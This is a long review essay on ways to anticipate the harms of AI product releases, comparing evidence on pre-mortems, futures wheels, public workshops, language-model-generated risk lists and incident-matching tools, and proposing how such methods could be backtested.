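The pre-mortem teams may have done better because they wrote before they talked, rather than because they imagined a failure. In Klein's procedure, people privately write down reasons for the imagined failure before anybody speaks, while in ordinary brainstorming they call out ideas in front of each other. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming in groups come up with fewer distinct ideas than people brainstorming individually. If writing first explains the teams' results, a company could get much of the benefit by having everyone bring a written list to its normal risk meeting. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some teams write privately about what *might* go wrong and others discuss aloud why the project *had* failed.

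### What does ordinary review find?

Brainstorming is also a weak proxy for the review a careful organisation already does. The best record of pre-mortems alongside such a review comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 pre-mortems held there over almost eight years, an average of 32 per session, and each session took about three hours. Project teams later went through their plans one activity at a time (design, permits, construction and so on) and brainstormed additional risks for each. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and 112 from the later reviews.

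The pre-mortems found far more risks than the later reviews, but they always came first, so they got credit for every risk that both methods would have found. If the reviewers would have found 300 of the pre-mortems' 425 risks without seeing the pre-mortem results, the pre-mortems would have added only 125. Nobody ran the review first, so the record doesn't show whether the true figure is near 125 or near 313.

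Ordinary review found 112 risks that the pre-mortems had missed. The teams had graded 19% of the pre-mortem risks as either high or beyond anyone's control, and EFCOG says that the later reviews found major, moderate and low risks in similar proportions. That suggests the pre-mortems missed about 20 serious risks. EFCOG's explanations are that the teams knew more about their projects by then and that the reviewers worked from lists of topics. Either would be a reason for a release team to keep its checklist and to repeat the pre-mortem as the product takes shape.

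EFCOG did not check which of the 425 risks occurred, so neither method's hit rate is known. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) attempted to measure a hit rate on a live project, though without a pre-mortem. It compared three ways of planning the same web page for a client, two of which used AI. The team that planned without AI held an ordinary risk discussion and wrote down 11 risks. The researchers divided this by the 14 risks that materialised to get a "risk capture rate" of 78.6%. If an ordinary discussion really catches that many, a pre-mortem can add little, at least on a small technical project.

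The figure is probably too generous. It is the number of risks written down divided by the number that occurred, so 11 out of 14 is a hit rate only if all 11 occurred. At least one didn't, because the team checked in advance for a clash between two pieces of software and avoided it. With only one team for each way of planning, the result could also depend heavily on who was on each team. Still, pre-mortem researchers could copy the basic design by writing the list before work starts, logging what goes wrong, and comparing the two.

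Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a pre-mortem instruction on language models' forecasts, which can be checked against real events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they asked four models from 2024 to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about events in the following weeks, and varied the instructions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The pre-mortem instruction improved the score by 0.008, compared with model averages of about 0.21 to 0.23. An effect that small could easily be chance.

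Today's models are far more capable, so the number itself is out of date. The test also can't show whether a pre-mortem draws out doubts that people have kept to themselves, because the model answered the question alone, without a boss present.

### Do people act on what they find?

A team can foresee a failure and still not change its plan, but cadets in military training at Michigan Tech did act on the problems they found. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 cadets (52 in a fuller account from the following year) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made significantly fewer errors, and they took no longer to complete the course as a whole.

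This is one of the few experiments that measured how the plan turned out. It compared against the teams' normal practice, as a company would want. But cadets who make a mistake on an obstacle find out within minutes, and the same team can fix it. They also didn't have to foresee how other people would change their behaviour over the following year.

Results were less encouraging on a longer project. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, who held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to build a video game. On average, a team named 17.8 different reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. One common reason was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams revised their plans to simplify it. Roose and colleagues call this surprising, although cutting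 levels means giving up something the team wanted to build, whereas most other fixes only add work. Delaying or narrowing an AI release also means giving up something the team wanted.

One way to stop people from ignoring the list is to make the next step depend on it. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Before answering a request, the model has to list possible harms, work out their consequences, and turn them into constraints on its answer. The researchers tested this on harmful requests about medicine, law and finance, and other models graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. For one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score fell from 3.38 to 2.17, compared with 2.64 when the model was simply told to be safe. The tests measured harm in the answer itself, not second-order consequences, but they suggest that a list of harms is more useful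 when whoever writes it must also follow it.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the pre-mortem. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people recruited online forecast basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615), or guessed how many anagrams they could solve (85). Some then imagined that their prediction or goal had turned out badly and gave at least two reasons. Others imagined that it had turned out well, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or did nothing.

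The pre-mortem again lowered confidence, most clearly compared with imagining success. But people who did it were also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, which psychologists call self-serving attribution. When everyone was later given a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, the people who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it.

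The participants in these studies worked alone, often predicting games they could not influence, so the studies don't test whether a pre-mortem gets a silent colleague to speak. Blaming outside causes can also be accurate. A basketball fan's prediction often fails through bad luck, and many of the second-order harms of an AI release come from other people's reactions. For the insurance-appeals tool, one of the most useful entries on the list is "insurers bought software to answer the letters", which is outside the company's control.

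It is a mistake for the team to treat such an entry as somebody else's fault and move on. The company can't stop insurers from automating, but it could limit how many appeals go out each week, or ask insurers before the launch how they would handle patients who appeal by phone. Klein's 2022 class added a question about what participants themselves could do, which pushes people towards answers like these. None of these experiments tested whether the question makes people more likely to act.

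## Do teams find more AI harms with a futures wheel?

Researchers have tested the futures wheel much less than the pre-mortem, but they have tried it on AI products. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people in teams of four to seven. Each team listed the benefits and risks of an imaginary AI product and suggested ways to reduce the risks. Six teams worked on a companion chatbot for emotional support, and the other four on a system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants.

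Each team used one of three methods. Free-form teams started with a blank canvas. Futures-wheel teams wrote "Chatbot companions will become mainstream" (or the equivalent statement for the kidney case) in the middle and filled three rings under the rule of unanimity. Teams doing *empathy mapping* picked two characters, one easy to relate to and one not, and wrote down what each sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Half of the teams also had an AI assistant. Each workshop lasted an hour and 45 minutes.

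Govers and colleagues told the teams to look for specific risks that a developer could realistically address. "Mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was acceptable. This instruction avoids vague entries that make a map impossible to score, but it may also lead people to focus on the chatbot's behaviour rather than on how schools, employers or insurers react.

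Five raters then scored each risk on six scales:

- plausibility, from 1 to 5: could this arise from the product?
- probability, from 1 to 7: how likely is it to occur?
- severity, from 1 to 5
- uniqueness, from 1 to 3: is it specific to this product?
- novelty, from 1 (mundane) to 3 (imaginative)
- engagement, from 1 to 5: how easy is the risk to engage with or apply?

The raters came from a pool of 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They all worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week, but they didn't have to know anything about transplants. They agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), so their scores were consistent, though not necessarily right. A risk with a low uniqueness score can also still matter. For example, any tool that writes cover letters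 could make employers stop trusting cover letters, but Freelancer would still have wanted to know about that risk.

### More risks, but not better ones

The appendix to the study breaks the risks down by method:

| Method | Chatbot: risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Kidney system: risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | not used | – | – |
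| Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 14 | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 14 | 3.68 | 3.88 |
| Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Empathy mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 54 | 3.71 | 3.30 |

Govers and colleagues dropped free-form brainstorming for the kidney system because they had seen "a clear advantage for structured methods" in the chatbot workshops. In quality, that advantage belonged to empathy mapping, whose chatbot risks scored highest on all six scales. The wheel's chatbot risks scored below the free-form ones for plausibility and probability in every ring, and only slightly above them for severity. The wheel's advantage was the number of risks it produced, 111 across its three rings.

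The wheel's lead over free-form work may be smaller than it looks. The chatbot risks in the appendix add up to 256, but the main results list only 176 for the six chatbot teams. The raters also scored notes from five earlier workshops about the chatbot, which Govers and colleagues had used to design the assistant, and the appendix probably includes these. If so, four teams used the wheel, four used empathy mapping and three worked free-form, averaging about 28, 20 and 22 risks per team. The wheel's lead then shrinks from two-thirds to a quarter, and empathy mapping comes last.

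The kidney figures do match the main results. In that case, teams using the wheel found 34 risks, while teams using empathy mapping found 54. Perhaps imagining a worried patient is easier than working out how a transplant service would respond to new software. However, the raters judged the wheel's kidney risks to be more severe, especially those in the first two rings.

For a release review, which ring the risks fall in matters more than how many there are. The second and third rings held 78 of the 111 risks (70%) on the chatbot wheels and 20 of 34 (59%) on the kidney wheels. So the wheel gets people to write down effects of effects, which standard evaluation mostly leaves out. But nobody sorted the free-form and empathy-mapping risks by order, and some of those may have been second-order too, so we can't compare the methods on this. It's also unclear how many of the wheel's risks were missing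 from the other teams' lists.

Plausibility fell from ring to ring, as it should if later entries depend on uncertain earlier ones. But rated probability fell only slightly for the chatbot, from 4.51 in the first ring to 4.34 in the third on the seven-point scale, whereas the chance on the insurance tree fell steeply with each step. The raters may have judged each risk on its own, without considering what had to happen first. Whatever the reason, a team shouldn't use scores like these as probabilities on an impact tree.

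### One team for each combination

Each of the ten workshops used a different combination of product, method and assistant, so only one team tried each combination. The effect of the method therefore can't be separated from the effect of the people who used it.

The teams differed in expertise. In the two chatbot teams that used empathy mapping, eight of the nine members were AI experts by the study's breakdown, compared with four of nine in the wheel teams and four of eleven in the free-form teams. Empathy mapping may have scored best because experts write more plausible risks.

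Many of the differences are statistically significant. However, the statistical model, as Govers and colleagues describe it, accounts for the method and the assistant but not for the team. The three chatbot teams with an assistant listed 96 risks, each rated five times. The model treats these 480 ratings as separate pieces of evidence, although they all concern the output of three conversations. A significant result therefore suggests that other raters would also prefer those notes, but it is much weaker evidence that three new teams with an assistant would write better notes than three new teams without one.

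The study is best read as a pilot. It shows that strangers can fill a wheel with specific AI risks in under two hours, and it gives a rough idea of what the rings will contain. It can't show which method a company should choose. Testing that would take perhaps ten teams per method, all working on the same product, and someone to check which risks only one method found.

### What did the AI assistant add?

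The assistant was a sidebar running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is far weaker than today's. It could give hints, suggest risks, group similar notes and look up past incidents. Govers and colleagues report that chatbot teams with the assistant produced 48% more "impacts", a word that covers benefits, risks and mitigations. The counts for each type show a much smaller gain in risks:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without |
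|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The chatbot total rose by 48%, but risks rose by only 20%. They made up 16 of the 79 extra entries, and the rest were benefits and mitigations. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues write that the assistant yielded 22% more impacts, but the totals in their table give 41%. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone (33 against 27), so it is probably an error. Kidney risks rose by only four, or 10%. The two kidney teams with the assistant had 14 members in total, while the two without it had 11, and three extra people could easily account for four extra risks.

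The number of mitigations for the kidney system doubled, and the raters judged them slightly more effective. That could be a benefit, but this assistant would be little help to a team that wants a longer list of harms.

Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people wrote themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while those the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could do. They got this impression from reading the notes and didn't count the risks of each kind. If it's right, the assistant was best at suggesting the kind of risk that benchmarks and red-teaming already look for. Most teams preferred to think first and consult the assistant when they got stuck or ran short of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

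For the chatbot, people with the assistant were less anxious afterward, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more comfortable using the product or recommending it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97). One participant said the exercise showed how hard developers were trying to reduce the risks. This has a drawback for a release review because, as with the flu-plan pre-mortems, solutions could reassure people even if they don't work.

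### Making the wheel easier to use

Some people find the wheel hard. Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinventing the Wheel*, adapted it for designers and engineers over four online workshops. Several participants were used to starting from a problem and looking for a solution, so they struggled to speculate freely while also making each entry follow directly from the one before. In the adapted version, Future Ripples, people write privately for about ten minutes before sharing their best ideas, much as in a pre-mortem.

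They also tried Jerome Glenn's remedy for one-sided wheels, dividing the wheel into subject areas. The first workshop used no divisions, and it was too easy to think only about technology. In the second, they split the wheel into sectors such as social, economic and legal, but found that this kept ideas separate and hampered the brainstorming. From the third workshop on, they used an undivided wheel again, labelled each entry with its subjects afterwards, and used the next ring to cover the missing subjects. On a wheel about clothing designed for online meetings, people wrote that making clothes would produce less waste, but also that clothes with circuits in them would be harder to recycle.

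The labels seem a sensible compromise, but the evidence for them is weak. Most of the participants were the researchers, who judged the method largely from their own notes, without a comparison group. They tried it on an outside team only in the last workshop, with three materials scientists working alongside one of the researchers.

### Harms named by people outside the industry

Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) modeled a much larger public exercise on Future Ripples, which they describe in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*. It involved 76 people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan, split into 14 groups. Each group chose a question such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" and mapped the consequences in up to four rings. When ideas ran out, a facilitator handed out cards with critical questions and examples of past AI failures. The groups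 then voted on which consequences to discuss and rated their likelihood and severity.

Ten of the 14 groups chose education. When asked who would gain nothing or be harmed, three groups in Nigeria and three in Japan named people who would be left out, such as children without devices and older people without technical knowledge. Groups in all three countries worried about workers, including teachers who might lose their jobs. One Nigerian group listed booksellers, presumably because pupils with an AI tutor would buy fewer books. Another listed retired people, who would never use the tutor but would still be harmed by the misinformation it spread. Groups also raised overreliance on AI, and one group each in Germany and Nigeria mentioned harm to the environment.

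The booksellers are a good example of what a map can add, since neither a benchmark of an AI tutor nor a trial in a school would involve them. But the wheel may not have prompted this answer, which came from a later worksheet where Hohendanner and colleagues had added a space for anyone "potentially harmed". A company could end any meeting by asking who might be harmed.

Hohendanner and colleagues had no group of AI developers map the same questions, so their results can't show which of these harms developers would have missed. The cards also drew on published research, so participants may have got some of the harms from experts. The 76 participants were not typical of the public, since they had volunteered, most already liked AI, and 54 had a university degree. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) describes a wider series with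 284 people in six countries, which also covered AI that processes faces.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a study of the statements researchers wrote about their papers' possible effects on society, which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requesting in 2020. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) reviews 35 of the accepted papers and finds that the statements often overlooked vulnerable groups, treated "harm" as harm to a company or a mass disaster, or passed responsibility to whoever used the work later. People without internet access and retired people who never use the product are the kind of stakeholders such statements leave out. But the contrast is only suggestive, because writing a few paragraphs at the end of a technical paper is very different from discussing schools for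 hours.

Stories are another way to involve the public. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot, and the best tenth earned a $2 bonus. Unlike a wheel, which branches out from one event, a story follows a few people through one chain of events. This may make it easier to see why an effect would matter to them. However, people can overestimate how likely a detailed story is, an error that Tversky and Kahneman described.

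The effects people wrote about varied with their social background and their attitudes to AI, so whom a company invites will influence which harms it hears about, whatever method it uses. Kieslich and colleagues argue for asking the public partly because developers tend to be too optimistic about their own systems. However, they compared the 106 writers only with one another, not with developers.

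### Do computer scientists think it can be done?

A good method won't help if the people building AI refuse to use it. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) write that computer scientists often think it is impossible to anticipate a technology's effects. They didn't measure this themselves, and the two works they cite support it only indirectly. In the first, Boyarskaya and colleagues examined the NeurIPS statements. A few statements said that effects were hard to foresee, but others confidently asserted that the work would do no harm. In the second, Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock argue that calling a consequence "unintended" lets people avoid responsibility for effects they could have foreseen.

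For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. The interviewees generally thought considering unintended consequences was important, but they rarely did it. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and the pressure to make fast progress and publish.

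A futures wheel is a formal process, so it could remove the first barrier. It does not address the second, and it takes an afternoon, so it would probably need a fixed place in the release schedule. Twenty academics cannot represent the whole field, though all of them had some industry experience.

### A named harm may never happen

None of these studies checked whether the harms people named later occurred. Govers and colleagues counted risks and asked raters how likely they seemed, so a team could score well by listing plausible harms that never occur, and a strange but accurate prediction might score badly.

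Naming a harm may not require foresight. Companion chatbots such as Replika were already popular in 2025, and the assistant could bring up real cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. A participant who then wrote "romance fraud" on the board was recalling a known harm. A fair test would exclude harms already on record at the time of the workshop and check the rest against later events. The workshops took place in June and July 2025, so anyone with the original notes could start this test now.

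Katzman and colleagues object to judging anticipation by its accuracy, because prevented harms look like false alarms. Prevention can also lower the hit rate, the share of actual harms that were on the map. Suppose a product would cause ten harms if nobody intervened, and the map includes eight of them. If the company prevents four of those eight, six harms occur and only four of them were on the map, so the hit rate falls from 80% to 67%.

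But this is a reason to keep checking with better records. A reviewer can still count the two harms that happened but that nobody had named. If the company also records what it did about each entry, the reviewer can judge whether a listed harm that didn't happen was a false alarm or one the company may have prevented.

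## Can language models draw the map?

A team needs an afternoon to fill in a futures wheel, while a language model can do it in minutes for well under a dollar. Software companies already sell AI tools for this work. Govers and colleagues mention 4Strat, whose planning software combines futures wheels with an AI risk generator and whose users include the European Commission. They point out that nobody has evaluated whether the AI in such products improves an assessment. The research group that ran the chatbot and kidney workshops tested model-generated wheels and risk lists in two experiments from 2026.

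### Six simulated participants

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had a model fill wheels for four AI products, which they chose to range from the familiar to the speculative:

- a companion chatbot, already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, available in test versions
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, in small trials
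- an app that would match people seeking an assisted death with providers, which existed only as an idea

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, played six participants, each with a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The participants never saw each other's answers. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final entries were risks, so the wheel showed hardly any benefits.

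The first two rounds followed the ordinary futures wheel. In the last round, the model had to list "systemic" consequences, meaning those that affect, for example, public health, basic rights or society as a whole and can spread at scale. It also had to word every implication as a present certainty. One run for the companion chatbot produced 19 first-order, 60 second-order and 100 third-order entries.

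Only the third-order entries went on to the next step, where each participant labelled its own as risks, benefits or unclear. Three of the researchers labelled the 75 entries from one run by hand and found 25 risks, all of which the model had also labelled as risks. Another model then merged the six lists and removed duplicates.

Because a model's answers vary, Fröhling and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Filtering left between 32 and 58 risks, and removing duplicates reduced that to between 27 and 47. Few new risks appeared after about 20 runs, so more runs with the same instructions would probably add little, but the list could still be incomplete.

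### How did people compare?

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels on a website. The experts were teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, doctors and nurses for the assisted-dying app, and software professionals for the chatbot. Thirty-six of the participants could ask an AI for suggestions. All 84 people worked alone, although the futures wheel is normally a group exercise.

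Without AI help, the experts named 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople named 14 to 20. With help, each group named 13 to 33, about as many as the model did.

Then, 290 professionals who work with AI rated the risks. They judged 84% to 100% of the model's risks to be systemic, depending on the product. Among risks named by people without AI help, the share ranged from 12% (experts on the griefbot) to 100% (experts on the assisted-dying app, who named only seven risks).

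The individual ratings show a smaller gap. Fröhling and colleagues give them for three of the products, with experts and laypeople combined:

| | Toy: model | Toy: people | Griefbot: model | Griefbot: people | Assisted dying: model | Assisted dying: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% | 68% | 78% | 52% | 78% | 63% |
| Likelihood (1–5) | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
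| Severity (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Novelty (1–5) | 2.88 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Must learn a lot first (1–5) | 3.60 | 2.54 | 3.63 | 2.75 | 3.65 | 2.95 |

The people in this table had no AI help. The gap is smaller here probably because a yes-or-no verdict on each risk hides disagreement. If 60% of raters call each of ten risks systemic, a majority vote classifies all ten as systemic.

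Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret. The raters used nearly the same definition of "systemic" that the model had been given, so a high share partly shows that the model followed its instructions. Also, 170 people rated the model's risks and a different 120 rated the human ones, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could come from differences between the two groups of raters.

In their abstract, Fröhling and colleagues write that the experts' risks were fewer and less systemic but that raters judged them more likely. The detailed ratings don't support the claim about likelihood. Raters thought the model's risks were more likely for the griefbot, and there was no clear difference for the other two products. The main text also describes the risks people identified as more severe and less novel, but in the table the model's risks are more severe for all three products, and none of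 the differences in novelty is statistically significant. These comparisons leave out the companion chatbot, and the experts' results might differ if separated from those of laypeople, but the safest reading is that the model's risks were about as likely and as novel as those people identified.

The largest difference was in how much raters felt they had to learn before they could engage with a risk. The model's entries are often so broad that it's hard to tell whether they have come true. One entry for the companion chatbot was that "societal inequalities deepen significantly", leading to "widespread social unrest and instability". A layperson thinking about the toy wrote that a child might lose friends who see the child playing with AI more than with them. A researcher could check that in a school, whereas almost any bad year could count as one of widespread unrest. The breadth of the model's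 entries may also explain why raters called so many of its risks systemic.

### What the specialists threw out and added

Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists, four of them PhD candidates, about the three less mature products. The specialists found the generated lists broad, and some said the lists included risks they had never considered. They discarded entries that could apply to any AI product, and one said of a privacy risk that "data breaches happen all the time".

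Another specialist doubted that anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots. The wheel contained the steps in between, but the specialists' cards showed only the final risk and its impact. A release team should keep the whole chain, because people need to debate the links. In the insurance example, a list of third-order risks would include longer waits but omit their cause, the automated replies that the company could watch for.

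The specialists added 19 risks of their own. One asked what happens if a child tells the toy that someone is harming them, and whether the child's report would reach the school or the police. A toymaker could act on this before release by designing an alert and testing it. The two toy specialists also raised electronic waste as a risk, while the model had produced no environmental risks for any of the four products.

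Current models would probably write sharper entries than GPT-4.1 mini. In 2025, Fröhling and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but they did not have anyone rate GPT-5's risks. They chose the smaller model because it cost roughly 1/75 as much per run.

### Does a generated list help a human team?

A company could also give a team the risks the model identifies as a starting point. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia tested this for a companion chatbot in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (2026).

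The system begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other roles that affect the product or are affected by it, then those roles name others, and so on. This brings in roles such as parents and clinical pharmacists. The system links each role to the ones that role named, forming tight clusters with a few connections between them, which network scientists call a small world. Each simulated person reads the risks written by the roles that link to it, then writes its own.

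The system ranks the risks by who named them. A role scores highly if it often lies on the shortest path between two others, a measure called *betweenness centrality*. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that someone who connects two groups may notice problems that neither group sees. On a five-point scale for novelty, the risks that this method ranked highest averaged 3.48, compared with 2.98 for risks from simulated people without the network and 2.32 for risks from a single request to a model.

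These novelty scores come from raters who scored 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in earlier workshops. A generated risk could enter the comparison only if it matched one of those 244. The comparison therefore excluded any risk that no practitioner had named, although those are the risks a company would hope to get from the system.

Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched a risk generated by any version of the system. By this count, a company that replaced its workshop with the system would lose more than half of the risks that practitioners wrote down. Nobody knows how many of the other 136 will turn out to be real harms, and some matches may have gone unnoticed.

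Zhou and colleagues then recruited 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, and split them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report listing risks that the practitioners had named, and six read one listing the same number of generated risks. Every team then filled in a futures wheel. The table shows the average number of risks per team:

| | Practitioners' list (5 teams) | Generated list (6 teams) |
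|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole difference is in the outer rings, where a release team most needs help. But the study had only 11 teams, and Zhou and colleagues report neither a significance test nor how much the teams varied. The gap of 5.5 risks per team comes to 33 across six teams, and two teams that listed unusually many risks could account for all of it. Nobody rated the quality of the risks the teams listed.

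All 11 teams used a wheel, so the experiment tests the starting list but can't show whether the wheel works. No team started without a list, so the generated list may have helped, or the practitioners' list may have held people back.

What the teams read seems to have influenced what they wrote. Half of the 20 generated risks printed in the appendix concern technical capability, such as the system missing signs that a user is in crisis. The teams that read that list named an average of 3.5 risks involving the AI system's failures and limitations, while the other teams named none. The practitioners' list included hacking and privacy, and its readers named slightly more risks in that category (1.5 versus 1.0). A company that hands out a list before a workshop can expect participants to repeat some of its ideas.

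### Are people or models better at systemic risks?

Fröhling and colleagues' result conflicts with what Govers and colleagues noticed in their workshops, where the risks people wrote themselves seemed more systemic than the AI's suggestions. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies used versions of GPT-4.1.

The models' instructions are a better explanation. Fröhling and colleagues asked their model for effects on society as a whole, while the workshop assistant helped teams look for specific risks that a developer could address. Zhou and colleagues' system provides a partial check, since they asked its simulated people for risks that might affect their own group. Without an instruction to think about society, 4 of the 20 generated risks in the printed report come under systemic impact, compared with 6 of the 20 from practitioners. Two lists of 20 can't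 settle the matter, but anyone could easily test the explanation by rerunning the six simulated participants without the definition in the last round.

The setting may matter too. Govers and colleagues' participants, many of them AI experts, talked to each other for most of two hours, whereas Fröhling and colleagues' participants worked alone on a website. People in a group can lengthen a chain by building on each other's entries, but neither study compared the two settings. Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain much, at least for the toy, where 40% of the risks teachers named and 43% of those laypeople named counted as systemic.

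Fröhling and colleagues tested whether access to AI suggestions makes the risks people identify more systemic, and found no consistent effect. The share of ratings that called a risk systemic fell from 68% to 54% for the toy, rose from 52% to 66% for the griefbot, and stayed at 63% for the assisted-dying app.

A team that wants second-order consequences from a model should therefore ask for them explicitly, along with the steps that lead to each one. People should probably write their own entries first, because Zhou and colleagues' teams seem to have followed their lists closely, though no experiment has compared this order with the reverse.

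### Starting from past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three predecessors of the system it presents. AHA!, from 2023, prompts a language model for examples of how a planned AI system could harm particular groups of people. BLIP, from 2024, collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles and sorts them by type. Farsight, also from 2024, works while a developer is writing a prompt. It retrieves reports of incidents relevant to the prompt and lets the developer explore and edit a set of possible uses, affected people and harms.

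RiskLens compares new products with a collection of 2,034 recorded AI incidents. The language model GPT-4o classifies each product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system ranks the incidents by how well their features and descriptions match the product and shows the top five. For each one, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product.

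Some of the matches are useful. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording of the descriptions returned a case of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous challenge to a user. In 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o chose the RiskLens match 212 times (86%). GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores that Tang and colleagues used to train the ranking. This favours RiskLens, but one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

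Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mainly graduate students and researchers, draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks and revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher than their originals on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. The study had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour improving a plan may well prefer the new version whatever tool they used.

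Their feedback led to 13 more features, among them vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. With these added, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 224 of 245 comparisons (91%). But Tang and colleagues had also rewritten the judging criteria based on the same feedback, so the rise from 86% doesn't show that the matches improved.

One participant asked for a diagram of how a failure spreads and what damage it ultimately causes, which is close to asking for an impact tree. Tang and colleagues did not build one, but they added a feature for whether a harm spreads or stays contained. That feature carried almost no weight in the retrained ranking (0.006, compared with 0.839 for the deployment setting). RiskLens is better suited to finding similar failures than to tracing what a failure leads to.

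The incident collection may limit what the tool can find, because databases like this one record events that somebody noticed and reported. A privacy leak has a date and victims, but no single event marked when employers on Freelancer stopped trusting cover letters. An incident database can easily leave out gradual second-order harms of that kind, and a tool that searches it would then miss them.

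### Recall or foresight?

Like the workshop participants, a model that lists harms from companion chatbots may be repeating known harms instead of predicting them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, unhealthy reliance on the chatbot in place of real relationships was one of the risks with the highest possible novelty score. Yet Zhou and colleagues concede that earlier research had documented this harm, and cite a 2018 study of technology and loneliness among older people. Fröhling and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their chatbot risks were already well known, and describe the risks that language models list as "reconfigurations of what has already been anticipated".

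When the answers to a test are in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memorization. Researchers call this problem *contamination*. It is worse for a model than for a workshop participant, because the model was trained on far more text than a person has read.

Recall is still useful to a company. A team that forgets a well-known harm is as likely to cause it as one that never heard of it, and using a model is an easy way to check for omissions. But recall doesn't show that Freelancer could have gotten a warning from a model in early 2023, because a current model asked about an AI cover-letter button could draw on papers that describe what happened.

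Choosing a product that doesn't exist yet avoids some of this problem, but leaves no outcomes to check. The assisted-dying app had caused no harm that could have appeared in the model's training data, and nobody can say which of its 24 listed risks are correct predictions. A proper test needs a product whose effects the scorers know but that are missing from the model's training data.

### What a proper backtest would involve

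For the Freelancer button, the test would need a model whose training data end before 19 April 2023, with no access to the web. The stated end date isn't enough, because developers sometimes update a model with later material. The testers should first ask about events after that date and reject the model if it can describe them. They should also use a product description written before the launch and avoid questions such as "how might employers respond?", which would reveal part of the answer.

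The testers must select the products by a rule, such as taking every AI feature that a group of companies launched in a given quarter. If they choose only launches that went wrong, a model that predicts disaster every time will do well. Some of the products should have caused no serious harm, so that false alarms count against the map.

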